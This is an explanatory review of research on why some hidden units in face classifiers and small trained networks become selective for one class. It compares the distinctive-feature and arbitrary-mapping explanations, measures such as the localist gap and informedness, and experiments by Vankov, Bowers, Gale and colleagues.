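# Visual distinctiveness and selective units in face classifiers

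## What the question asks and how selectivity is measured

A face classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs a code for the person in it. Its hidden units, which lie between input and output, each turn an image into a single number, called an activation. (A filter in a convolutional network produces one number for each position in the image, and researchers reduce these to one, for example by taking the largest.) Training adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between units, until the network gives the right code for each photograph. Nobody assigns tasks to individual hidden units. Most respond, to varying degrees, to photographs of many people, but some, called selective units, respond more to one person than to anyone else.

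Neuroscientists have found brain cells that behave similarly. The best known is a neuron in a human hippocampus that responded selectively to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) traces psychology's matching work on artificial networks to 1995, when Berkeley and colleagues began plotting each hidden unit's response to a range of inputs.

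Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, trained a network with 500 hidden units on 400 black-and-white photographs, ten of each of 40 people. After training, hidden unit 312 responded only to photographs of the ninth person. The trained networks had six such person-specific codes on average, so most of the 40 people had none, even though everyone had the same number of photographs and a target code drawn in the same way. The network identified the people without such codes through activity across many units.

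This raises two questions. The first is why selective units arise at all, when the network could do the whole task without them. The second is why they arise for these people and not for the rest. Answering one may not answer the other. For instance, selective units might appear only when the network has to give several photographs the same output, but that requirement was the same for all 40 people, so it cannot explain what was special about the ninth. An unusual pair of glasses might explain why the ninth person got a unit, but not why the network used one unit when it could have used fifty. In a conference summary of the same experiment, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, Bowers (2017) left even the first question open, suggesting that either the many-to-one task or the images themselves might be responsible.

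### Localist and distributed codes

The standard definitions of localist and distributed codes come from work on neural networks in the 1980s. In a localist code, one unit stands for one item. In a distributed code, each item activates many units and each unit takes part in representing many items. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), add that a code is localist or distributed only relative to some set of items, which matters a good deal for faces. Their example is a model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words.

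The same holds for a unit that responds to glasses. It is localist relative to the attribute "wears glasses", but whether it is localist relative to people depends on how many of the people photographed wear them. If only one does, the unit is localist, and if eight do, it is distributed. The weights could be identical in both cases, with only the set of photographs differing.

Selectivity also differs from sparseness, as Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) point out in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*. A code is sparse if each input activates few units, whereas a unit is selective if few inputs activate it. A network can have one without the other. For example, each face may activate only a handful of units, while each of those units is also active for dozens of other faces.

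### Two explanations

The first explanation is that the favoured people look distinctive. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose one person in the set wears thick dark frames in all ten photographs and nobody else wears glasses. Strong weights on a few pixels around the eyes are then enough to give a high sum for those ten photographs and a low one for the other 390. This one unit is enough to identify the person if it has positive weights to the output units that should be on and negative weights to those that should be off. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, call a feature of this kind, shared by all members of a class, a "short-cut". In this strong form, the explanation answers both why selective units arise and why they arise for particular classes.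 Some classes have a feature that is sufficient to identify them, while the others lack one and need a combination of features spread over many units.

If this is right, the unit may not represent the person. Plaut and McClelland describe this problem in a neuron in a monkey's temporal lobe that responded strongly to one face out of 27. Unless experimenters systematically change that face, they cannot tell whether the cell responds to the whole face or to some aspect of it that is rare among the 27 but common elsewhere. Gale and colleagues give a similar example for classifiers. If every photograph of a tank has a blue sky, a unit selective for blue sky looks selective for tanks.

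The second explanation starts from the output code, the target pattern that the network must produce for a class. Many classifiers use a one-hot code, in which each class has one output unit that is on for that class and off for all others. Vankov and Bowers instead gave each person a random pattern in which half of the 50 output units were on. This mapping is arbitrary because the code bears no relation to how the person looks. Two such patterns differ on average in 25 of their 50 positions, however similar the two people look.

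Arbitrary codes put distributed representations at a disadvantage. A distributed code gives similar inputs similar patterns of hidden activity, which helps when similar inputs call for similar outputs. If two people look alike but have dissimilar output codes, the network has to turn a small input difference into a large output difference. Vankov and Bowers reason that it may then be better to keep the hidden patterns as different as possible. At the extreme, the patterns would share no active units, and they regard localist units as the most efficient way to achieve this. Plaut and McClelland, who defend distributed coding, accept the weaker claim that tasks in which similar inputs do not map to similar outputs, such as face recognition, produce sparser activity because this reduces interference. Sparser activity does not amount to a unit for one person, however, and after their own simulations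 Vankov and Bowers judged the pressure towards localist units to be weak.

The arbitrary mapping is at least a coherent explanation of why selective units arise, but it is less clear which people it predicts will get them. The pressure to separate should be greatest where a face has close lookalikes with very different codes. Taken literally, the argument therefore favours people with ordinary faces, which is the opposite of what the distinctive-look explanation predicts. It also implies that redrawing the output codes could change which people get selective units. This would not happen with one-hot codes, because any two differ in exactly two positions and so no person's code makes separation harder than another's.

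The explanations can also be combined. The arbitrary mapping might create a general pressure towards separate codes, which the network might form most easily for distinctive faces. Selectivity might also depend on how often a class appears in training and on chance differences between training runs.

### What counts as a distinctive face

Research on human face recognition describes distinctiveness using the "face space" model, which Valentine set out in 1991. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reviews it. Each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary, such as face width, the distance between the eyes or apparent age, though the model does not fix the list of dimensions. Faces cluster around the average, so a typical face lies near the centre with many neighbours, while a distinctive face lies further out and has few. In a norm-based version, distinctiveness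 is the distance from the average face. An exemplar-based version stores no average, and distinctiveness depends on how few faces are nearby.

A distinctive face has few neighbours, so there are few faces to confuse it with. People recognise distinctive faces more accurately than typical ones, and they recognise distinctive celebrities faster. But when the task is to tell faces from jumbled faces, they take longer on distinctive faces. Distinctiveness therefore helps or hinders depending on the task, which work on networks needs to take into account.

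Two-dimensional drawings of face space can be misleading about how far faces lie from the average. Valentine and colleagues discuss a 1998 analysis by Burton and Vokey, who showed that with 1,000 normally distributed dimensions, almost all faces lie at about the same distance from the centre. If the dimensions are independent and have equal spread, that distance is about 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,000). Photographs of faces vary along far fewer independent directions than they have pixels, so the effect is weaker in practice, but distance from the average may still separate people less sharply than a drawing suggests.

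Researchers measure distinctiveness in several ways:

- For *Neural Correlates of Voice Learning with Distinctive and Non-Distinctive Faces*, the experimenters drew on ratings by ten young adults, who had scored 670 photographs from 1 (typical) to 6 (distinctive) by how far each face would stand out in a crowd.
- In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity*, the score is the distance between a face's shape and the average shape for faces of the same sex.
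- In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, a separately trained recognition network, ArcFace, supplies each face's average similarity to all the others and its similarity to its nearest neighbour.
- In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, the score comes from a hidden layer of the very network under study.

The last method suits that study, which compares how one network represents different groups of people, but using it to explain selective units would be circular. A unit that activates for only one person moves that person's hidden-layer representation away from everyone else's, so the person would score as distinctive because of the unit. Visual distinctiveness therefore has to mean a difference in the images themselves, or at least in a measure that does not depend on those hidden units.

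The short-cut explanation depends on a face having a single feature that identifies it, and even a sound measure of overall distance may miss this. An average face with a small scar on the forehead is close to the centre of face space on nearly every dimension, but the scar is enough to identify it. A face that is slightly unusual in twenty ways may be far from the centre without having any single feature that a unit could use.

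Distinctiveness is also separate from consistency within a class. Glasses identify a person only if the person wears them in every photograph. Photographs of one person can vary a great deal. In an experiment described in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, 20 viewers sorted 40 photographs of two people they did not know, 20 of each, into piles by identity. The median number of piles was 7.5, and no viewer made the two correct piles. The variation also differs from person to person, according to *Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning*, which lists lighting, camera lens, make-up and hairstyle among the things that change between days. A feature works as a short-cut only if it is common within the class and rare outside it, and distance from other people measures only the rarity.

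### Measures of selectivity

Researchers use several measures to decide whether a unit is selective. In the formulas below, A is the set of one unit's activations for all photographs of one person, and not-A is the set of its activations for all other photographs.

The strictest is the localist gap, which Vankov and Bowers used. For a unit that switches on for the person:

gap = min(A) − max(not-A)

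and for a unit that switches off for the person:

gap = min(not-A) − max(A)

If either gap is above zero, the unit's activations for the person's photographs are all higher or all lower than its activations for the other photographs, and the unit is localist. Some papers give the gap for off units a negative sign, so that with activations between 0 and 1 the scale runs from +1 to −1. Gale and colleagues (2018) use one formula for both cases, the smaller of min(A) − max(not-A) and max(A) − min(not-A). This formula is correct for on units, but for off units it returns the distance between the two extremes of the data. The second term alone would give the gap.

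It is debatable whether off units represent the class at all. Bowers and colleagues found four of them in a network that stored lists of words, and removed them one at a time. After they removed a unit that was off for the letter V, the network failed on 97% of the words without a V. They concluded that such units are better described as "anything-but" units, which are part of a distributed code for all the other letters. However, removing two of the four had little effect.

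Counting selective units also requires a threshold for the gap. Vankov and Bowers required 0.5, and Gale and colleagues (2018) only 0.05. The choice greatly affects the count. In the word-list network, Bowers and colleagues found selective units for 23 of 30 letters at a threshold of 0.1 and for 14 at 0.5. The gap also depends on the number of photographs tested. It is set by two images, the one inside the class that activates the unit least and the one outside it that activates the unit most, so adding photographs can shrink the gap but never widen it, and a gap from 400 photographs is not comparable with one from a million.

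The other measures allow exceptions. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compare them in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* and find that they give very different results for the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

Precision looks only at the images that activate the unit most strongly, usually the top 60:

precision = (images of the class among the top 60) / 60

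In earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, human raters judged what those 60 images had in common, and a unit scoring above 0.75 counted as an "object detector". Images of the class outside the top 60 don't affect the score. The score is also capped for small classes, since a unit can score at most 10/60, or 0.17, for a person with ten photographs.

Class-conditional mean selectivity compares averages, where μA is the unit's mean activation for the class and μnotA its mean for everything else:

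selectivity = (μA − μnotA) / (μA + μnotA)

Because this is a ratio, a unit that barely responds to anything can score highly. Means of 0.020 and 0.001 give 0.90.

Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of the localist gap for on units. It is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside the class:

recall at perfect precision = (images in A above max(not-A)) / (all images in A)

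A value of 1 means that the unit is localist.

Informedness sets a cut-off and asks how well the unit separates the class from the rest at that point:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of the class's images above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus one, and researchers report its highest value over all cut-offs. When the class is small, informedness can be high even with many false alarms. If all ten photographs of a person lie above the cut-off and so do 1% of 100,000 other images, informedness is 0.99, but 1,000 of the 1,010 images above the cut-off show someone else.

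The measures can disagree about the same unit. Suppose a unit responds at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75 to three photographs of a woman wearing glasses. For 100 photographs of other people, it averages 0.05, with one response at 0.20 and the rest below 0.15. The gap is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. If a fourth photograph shows the woman without glasses and the unit responds at 0.60, the gap falls to 0.40, so the unit passes a threshold of 0.05 but fails one of 0.5. The last column shows the results if the unit responds to the fourth photograph at 0.15 instead.

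| Measure | Three photographs with glasses | Fourth photograph at 0.60 | Fourth photograph at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localist gap | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Precision among the top 60 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Highest informedness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

One photograph is enough to remove the woman from the list of people with a localist unit, while barely changing her mean selectivity. The gap is larger for people who look the same in every picture, so a study that uses it to identify which people have units will tend to select consistent-looking people, whether or not their faces are unusual.

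## A small network trained on photographs of faces

Vankov and Bowers trained networks on three kinds of data, the last of which was photographs of 40 people. They were interested in arbitrary mappings in general and started with random patterns. They turned to faces only after the random patterns had produced no localist units. All three simulations used arbitrary output codes, so comparing them shows how much such codes can explain.

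### Why an arbitrary mapping might need localist units

The argument for localist units is based on interference. When similar inputs share hidden units, a weight change that corrects the output for one also alters the output for the other. Vankov and Bowers cite several earlier theories that make similar arguments. Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories in codes with little overlap, which would let a person quickly learn an arbitrary fact, such as the name that goes with a new face, without losing older memories. Farah argued in 1990 that linking objects to their names requires more selective codes than linking them to their meanings, because names are more arbitrary. Neither theory required a unit for each item, but the 2001 reading model of Coltheart and colleagues did, using localist word units to handle words that break the spelling rules.

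Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, had argued the opposite. They chose arbitrary mappings as the case where localist units seem most useful, and tried to show that distributed codes work even there. Their example maps written words to meanings, where a meaning is a set of features. Each hidden unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature that belongs to any of them. A word activates u hidden units, and a feature counts as present only if all u of them support it. A wrong feature gets through only if each of the u sets happens to contain another word with that feature. If each feature belongs to a proportion p of all words, the probability of this is:

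f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

With one word per unit (w = 1), the code is localist and f is zero. With 20 words per unit, ten active units and p = 0.01, f is about 0.000000025, so shared units are almost as reliable as dedicated ones. But f rises to 0.86 when p = 0.2, so the scheme needs sparse output codes unless training adjusts the weights to remove the errors.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network in which p was 0.2. It had 30 letter units, 20 hidden units and 30 meaning units, and it learned 20 words. There were enough hidden units for one per word, but each took part in many words. The network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one hidden unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. Typically the error rate rose slightly for several words, and no single word was lost. This is good evidence that an arbitrary mapping can work without localist units, although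 it comes from examining weights and removing units, not from a measure such as the localist gap.

The main opposing evidence came from Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a network to classify logic problems by type and validity, and found hidden units whose activations fell into separate bands. Berkeley reports in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* that the network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, and learned 576 problems. Hidden unit 8 had a mean activation of 0.82 for the 192 problems containing "not both ... and", 0.11 for those with "if ... then" and 0.03 for those with "or".

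This provides little evidence about arbitrary mappings, because validity follows rules and the mapping, though complex, was therefore not arbitrary. Two of the input units already encoded the connective, and among the problem types that Berkeley lists, "not both ... and" occurs only in disjunctive syllogisms. Unit 8 responded to an input feature that was sufficient for part of the task, as a unit selective for glasses might in a face classifier. Berkeley adds that unit 8 was not typical and most of the other hidden units were much harder to label.

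The two studies also used different activation functions. Most networks in this literature use a sigmoid, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a unit's summed input grows. Berkeley's network used a Gaussian function, which peaks at one sum and falls on both sides. In his review of deep networks, Bowers notes that Berkeley and colleagues found localist units with the Gaussian function but none with the sigmoid. Vankov and Bowers used the sigmoid throughout, so this difference does not affect comparisons among their simulations.

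### Random patterns

In Simulation 1, each network learned to pair random input patterns with random output codes, one code per pattern. The network had 500 input units, each either on or off, and each output code switched on half of the 50 output units. Vankov and Bowers varied three things:

- the share of input units that were on, at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%
- the number of patterns, at 100, 500 or 1,000
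- the size of the hidden layer, which the paper gives as 100, 500 and 1,000 units in one place and as 100, 200 and 400 in another

They trained ten networks in each of the resulting 36 conditions. They varied the share of active inputs because denser, more overlapping inputs had produced more localist units in their earlier work on short-term memory. Two patterns share on average 20 of their 100 active inputs at 20%, and 320 of their 400 at 80%.

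The changes affected how hard the task was. The average number of training trials rose from 9,767 for 100 patterns to 34,512 for 1,000. But no condition produced any localist units, even with the gap threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.3.

Localist units would have been easy to build. If each pattern has 100 active inputs, a hidden unit can have a weight of 1 from each input that is active in a chosen pattern and 0 from the rest. Its sum is then 100 for the chosen pattern and about 20 for any other, so a cut-off at 60 separates them. Such a unit was possible for every pattern, but the networks reached a low error without using this solution.

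Simulation 2 tested whether highly selective units would emerge if the network learned a many-to-one mapping. Image classifiers with such units learn to give many different pictures the same output, whereas in Simulation 1 each input pattern had its own. Vankov and Bowers therefore generated a prototype for each of 50 categories, made ten variations on it, and gave all ten the same output code. Each input value was now −1 or 1.

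They set the similarity between prototypes, and separately the similarity within categories, to a low value (0.2) or a high value (0.8). They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For patterns made of −1 and 1, two patterns with a similarity of 0.8 differ in 10% of their positions, and two with a similarity of 0.2 differ in 40%. The networks again learned no localist units at a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5.

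When the prototypes were dissimilar and the patterns within each category were similar, every category formed a compact group far from the others. Distance from other classes was evidently not enough to produce localist units, so this result counts against one version of the distinctiveness explanation.

Simulation 2 does not rule out the short-cut version, because its patterns contained no short-cuts. The random variation within categories changed every input in some patterns, so no single input could be present throughout one category and absent from all the others. The same random procedure also generated every category, so none was unusual in the way that some faces are. The simulation therefore could not have shown whether unusual classes are more likely to get selective units.

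### Photographs of faces

For Simulation 3, Vankov and Bowers shrank the 400 photographs in the AT&T Database of Faces to 45 by 37 pixels. Each of the 1,665 pixels had its own input unit, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1. The output codes were the same kind as before.

Two tasks used the same photographs. In the many-to-one task, all ten photographs of a person shared one output code, so there were 40 codes. In the one-to-one task, every photograph had its own code, so there were 400. Vankov and Bowers ran the simulation ten times.

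The person-specific units, six on average, appeared only in the many-to-one task. (The paper's discussion says six "out of 20 people", but the data set contained 40.) In his conference summary, Bowers shows a network with 16 localist units among its 500. This higher count may come from a lower threshold, since the journal article's picture of a trained network labels every unit with a selectivity above 0.3, whereas the usual criterion is 0.5.

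The text identifies only one person with a localist unit, person 9. The picture labels the other selective units with the number of the person they respond to and shows some of the photographs, but the paper does not describe the faces or mention hair, glasses or skin tone. It also does not compare people who had units with people who did not, or report whether the same people had units in all ten runs. The idea that the people with units looked distinctive is therefore a hypothesis about this experiment.

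Comparing the two tasks is more informative, because the photographs, the size of the network and the kind of output code were the same in both. Anything unusual about the ninth person's photographs was also present in the one-to-one task, but it did not produce a localist unit there. A distinctive look is therefore not sufficient to produce one, and any explanation of why selective units arise has to include the task.

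A plausible reason, though not one that Vankov and Bowers give, is that a person-specific unit helps produce the correct output more reliably in the many-to-one task. There, a unit that is on for all ten photographs of one person can push each of the 50 output units in the right direction every time. In the one-to-one task, the same ten photographs have ten unrelated codes, so any given output unit should be on for about five of them and off for the rest. A constant push from the person-specific unit then helps about as often as it hurts, so training would tend not to strengthen the unit's connections.

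The amount of training does not explain the difference. The localist units appeared in the many-to-one task, which the networks learned in 22,560 trials on average, compared with 130,228 for the one-to-one task.

### What the comparison can separate

| | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Simulation 3, one-to-one | Simulation 3, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random, 0 or 1 | Random, −1 or 1 | Photographs, 0 to 1 | Photographs, 0 to 1 |
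| Inputs per output code | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Output code | Random half of the units on | Random half of the units on | Random half of the units on | Random half of the units on |
| Localist units | None | None | None | Average of 6 |

Every column has an arbitrary output code, but only one has localist units, so arbitrary codes are not sufficient to produce localist units. The simulations cannot show whether arbitrary codes are necessary. That would require a comparison with non-arbitrary codes, such as similar codes for people who look alike.

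A many-to-one mapping is not sufficient either, since Simulation 2 had one. For photographs, it did make the difference between some localist units and none. It is tempting to conclude that the remaining ingredient is distinctive faces, but photographs differ from the random patterns in several other ways:

- Pixels have intermediate shades of grey, whereas the random inputs took only two values.
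- Neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Dark hair or a thick pair of frames alters dozens of inputs at once, and a hidden unit can add them into a large sum. The random patterns had no such patches.
- There were 1,665 inputs, against 500 in Simulation 1.
- People differ in how unusual they look and in how much their ten photographs vary. The random categories were all alike in both respects.
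- A set of photographs may share lighting, background or head position, and a unit that picked up one of these could look selective for the person.

Only some of these differences involve distinctiveness, and even then the distinctive feature might not be part of the face. Vankov and Bowers draw no conclusion about which difference matters. They point out that continuous-valued images and many-to-one mappings also occur together in the deep networks where other researchers had found selective units, but say they have no good intuition about why this combination should matter. Gale and colleagues investigated the question in their 2018 study, using generated inputs and outputs with known properties.

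Vankov and Bowers discuss a deep network that Le and colleagues trained in 2012 on ten million unlabelled images. One of its units responded selectively to faces, so a network can form a selective unit without a target code for the class. But telling faces from everything else is a much coarser distinction than telling one face from another, so the result does not show that a unit for one person could form in the same way.

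### Networks that hold several items at once

The same group had already found localist units in a different kind of network. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed their activity back into the hidden layer, to keep several words in short-term memory at once. The network learned localist units for letters and words, and the number of these units grew with the number of words it had to hold.

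Their explanation is the "superposition catastrophe", a problem with activating several distributed codes over the same units. Suppose four people have the following codes over four hidden units:

- Anna: units 1 and 2
- Ben: units 3 and 4
- Clara: units 1 and 3
- David: units 2 and 4

All four units are on when the network represents Anna and Ben together, and also when it represents Clara and David together, so the active units don't identify the pair. If each person has a separate unit, every combination is unambiguous.

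Bowers and colleagues tested this account in their word-list study. They trained the network on either single words or lists of up to nine words, drawn from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. Only lists from the larger vocabulary produced localist units, with an average of 12.4 at the 0.5 threshold over five repetitions. They argue that with 30 words the network could resolve an ambiguous blend by favouring familiar words, but with 300 too many combinations fitted the same blend.

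Lists from the larger vocabulary also took the most training, 15 million trials, so the length of training might also have explained the localist units. Bowers and colleagues tested this by training networks with fewer and fewer hidden units on single words. With only ten hidden units, training took ten million trials but produced no localist units at the 0.5 threshold.

The localist units contributed to the list network's performance. Bowers and colleagues removed the "on" units one at a time and tested the network on words containing the corresponding letter. It failed on 25% of these words on average, and on almost none of the words without the letter. The effect varied widely. Removing one unit for the letter I caused failure on every word containing it, while removing each of eight other units had no effect.

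The superposition catastrophe cannot explain the localist units in the face network, which processed one photograph at a time. The list network had to reproduce the letters it received, so its mapping from inputs to outputs was not arbitrary, yet it still formed localist units. Localist units therefore do not require an arbitrary mapping in general, although face classifiers might form them for other reasons.

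In the list network, each letter had exactly one input unit, so no letter was more distinctive than another, and the researchers chose vocabularies in which all the letters occurred at similar rates. Even so, 14 of the 30 letters had a localist unit at the 0.5 threshold and the rest did not. The cause may have been the random starting weights or small chance differences in the choice of words. Bowers and colleagues report the number of units across their five repetitions but not whether the same letters had them each time.

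An uneven distribution of localist units is therefore weak evidence that the favoured classes look different from the rest. If a network can develop these units for only 14 of 30 equally distinctive letters, the face network might have developed them for six of 40 people for reasons unrelated to their faces. The people did differ in appearance, so looks could still have mattered, but the number of favoured people doesn't show whether they did.

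A later doctoral thesis casts doubt on both of the group's explanations. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) varied how systematic the mapping was, or how far similar inputs had similar outputs. An arbitrary mapping is unsystematic, so on the interference argument it should produce more selective units. But Martin found that selectivity fell when a data set or an individual class became less systematic, and rose when it became more systematic. One of these experiments included both binary and continuous inputs, two activation functions and networks with between 10 and 500 hidden units. Martin also found that increasing the potential for superposition did not produce more highly selective units.

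The results on systematic mappings do not directly contradict the face experiment. Martin averaged a graded measure of selectivity across units, whereas Vankov and Bowers counted the few units that passed a strict threshold. A change in the mapping could lower the average while leaving a few localist units. But the result for individual classes suggests that a person who looks much the same in all ten photographs should tend to produce higher selectivity, whether or not the face is unusual, because a class in a many-to-one task is more systematic when its members resemble one another.

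## Artificial classes with known features and output codes

Vankov and Bowers found localist units with photographs, but the photographs differed from their random patterns in so many ways that the comparison could not show which difference mattered. In 2018, Gale and colleagues used generated inputs instead, so they knew exactly which features the members of each class shared and could change them. In a separate comparison, they kept the inputs the same and changed the output code.

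### Building an input

Each input is a string of 500 bits, and there are ten classes. In the standard data set, the recipe for a member of the third class is:

1. Divide the 500 positions into ten blocks of 50, one for each class.
2. Set all 50 bits of the third block (positions 101 to 150) to 1.
3. Pick 150 of the other 450 positions at random and set them to 1. Set the rest to 0.

Repeating the last step with new random picks gives 50 members of the class, and doing the same for the other classes brings the total to 500 inputs. All members of the third class share the 50 ones in their block, and any other similarity between them is due to chance.

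The block has little effect on overall similarity. Two members of the same class differ in 200 positions on average, and two members of different classes in about 244. But a hidden unit can easily use the block to separate the class from the others. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from each bit in the third block and 0 from all other bits. Its sum is 50 for every member of the class. In other inputs about a third of those bits are on by chance, so the sum averages 16.7, and the highest among the 450 inputs from other classes is about 26. Any cut-off between 26 and 50 separates the class from the rest. Each class's block is therefore a shortcut for identifying it, as glasses might be in a set of faces.

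### Training and counting

The networks had one hidden layer, with a varying number of sigmoid units, and 50 output units. Each class had an arbitrary output code with 25 of the 50 units on. Training lasted 45,000 epochs (passes through the data), and every network reached 100% accuracy. Gale and colleagues averaged results over at least ten networks for each condition.

They counted a unit as localist if the size of its gap was above 0.05, whether the unit was on or off for the class. Their two example units have gaps of about +0.12 and −0.2, where the minus sign means the unit is off.

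Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were localist. The number of localist units peaked in layers of 1,000 hidden units, and the percentage peaked in layers of 500. Gale and colleagues suggest that larger layers have so much spare capacity that they do not need localist units.

Chance alone would almost never produce such units. If a unit ranked the 500 inputs at random, the probability that the 50 members of a given class would take the top 50 places is less than one in 10^69. This calculation ignores that members of a class resemble each other even before training, so an untrained network is a better baseline. Vankov and Bowers found no localist units in their untrained networks, even at a threshold of 0.1.

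The effect of training time is less clear. Gale and colleagues report that the gaps kept growing as training continued, but that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy. They also say that longer training produces more localist units, probably because more units pass the threshold. Both statements can be true if selective units are those with any separation and localist units are those with gaps above 0.05. In that case, a condition that learns faster could end up with more localist units because all networks trained for the same number of epochs. Gale and colleagues raise this possibility for rectified linear units (hidden units that output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise), which train faster than sigmoid units and produced slightly more localist units.

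### Changing the shared feature

Networks formed more localist units when each class had fewer examples. Gale and colleagues suggest that a short-cut is a more efficient solution for a small class. Part of the effect may come from the measure, since the gap tends to be larger with fewer inputs.

Using fewer random 1s also increased the number of localist units. Gale and colleagues compared 150, 100 and 50 random 1s per input, and 50 produced by far the most localist units. With 50, an input from another class has on average 5.6 of the third block's bits on, and the highest count among the 450 such inputs is about 12. This raises the margin of the unit described above from 24 to 38.

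However, using fewer random 1s also moved the classes further apart overall. With 50 random 1s, two members of the same class differ in about 89 positions, and members of different classes differ in about 168. Gale and colleagues found that the two ranges of distances did not overlap with 50 random 1s but did with 100 or 150. It is therefore unclear from this result whether the networks responded to a clearer identifying feature or to greater overall distance.

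To test the importance of the shared feature more directly, Gale and colleagues damaged the block. Each time they generated an input, they switched a proportion P of its block bits from 1 to 0 at random, so different members lost different bits. They fitted these curves to the average number of localist units:

500 hidden units: 20.62 − 30.65√P

1,000 hidden units: 19.72 − 32.29√P

The curves fall steeply at first. Damage to 10% of the block reduces the number to about 10.9 and 9.5, roughly half the starting value. The curves reach zero near P = 0.45 and P = 0.37, although 0.45 is slightly beyond the fitted range, which ended at 0.4.

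The block was still informative at 40% damage. A class member has about 30 of its 50 block bits on, compared with an average of 16.7 for other inputs, and the networks still classified every input correctly. But the most extreme non-member has 26 on, so a unit that counts block bits has almost no margin for separating members from all other inputs. A feature that is merely more common in one class can support accurate classification without producing localist units.

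This supports the idea that a short-cut has to be present consistently. In this experiment, however, every member lost a few bits. Gale and colleagues did not test the case where one member loses the whole feature and the others keep it, as when a woman removes her glasses for one photograph.

### Why the random categories gave none

The random categories of Vankov and Bowers produced no localist units. One obvious difference is that their categories had no block of bits guaranteed to be the same in every member.

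The damage curves suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In Vankov and Bowers's tightest categories, members differed from their prototype in no more than about 10% of positions. At 10% damage, Gale and colleagues' networks still had around ten localist units, even though only a tenth of each input belonged to the block. If small departures from a shared pattern alone prevented localist units, the damaged blocks should have produced none either.

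The threshold may explain more of the difference between the two studies. Vankov and Bowers required a gap of 0.5 and also checked 0.4 and 0.3, whereas Gale and colleagues required only 0.05, and both of their example units would have failed at 0.3. Gale and colleagues report that most of their units had gaps above 0.05 but not how far above, so the count at 0.5 could be anywhere from zero to nearly all of them. Neither study reports a count at the other's threshold, so the threshold's effect on the difference between them remains untested. One study did test the effect of the block, at one threshold, by damaging it.

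Training length may also have contributed. Vankov and Bowers stopped training when the error fell below a set level, which took an average of 15,450 trials in the slowest group of conditions. If a trial is one pattern, that is about 31 passes through the data, compared with 45,000 in the later study. Since gaps grow with training, training may have stopped too early for small gaps to form.

None of this explains the face network, whose training also stopped early but whose person-specific units still passed the 0.5 threshold. If the two example units are typical, something about the photographs apparently produced larger gaps with less training than a shared block of binary inputs did.

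### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random subset of hidden units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Gale and colleagues applied it to the standard network and trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout level.

| Dropout | Networks | Mean localist units | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8 | 34 |
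| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4 | 29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7 | 41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15 | 57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0 | 125 |

The large increase occurs only above 50% dropout, which is more than people normally use. At 20% the mean falls, and with this many networks the fall is too large to attribute to chance.

Gale and colleagues argue that localist units protect against this kind of noise. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its units at every step. A class with one localist unit loses nothing 80% of the time and everything 20% of the time, and duplicate units reduce the risk further. This protection is weaker at 90% dropout, where localist units were most common. Each class had about seven of them, and all seven drop out together 48% of the time, so the network must often have relied on other units as well.

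Evidence from other work is mixed. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with random noise produces units that fire rarely and specialise, which fits the idea that noise encourages dedicated units. However, their units specialised in features such as edges, not classes. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites work by Morcos and colleagues in which dropout reduced selectivity without harming performance. They used a graded measure of selectivity, so their result, like Martin's, does not directly contradict a rise in the number of localist units.

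The same review casts doubt on the idea that networks form selective units because such units are useful. In experiments it describes, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Penalising it sometimes improved performance, and rewarding it made performance worse. Gale and colleagues inferred that localist units are beneficial from the number of them, and do not report removing any to see whether accuracy fell.

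### One-hot outputs

Gale and colleagues had avoided one-hot codes in most of their experiments because they worried that output units dedicated to single classes might produce similar units in the hidden layer. When they tried one-hot codes, the number of localist hidden units instead fell sharply, to very few, although the inputs still contained a complete block for every class. A short-cut in the input is therefore not enough to produce many localist units, and the output code strongly affects how many form.

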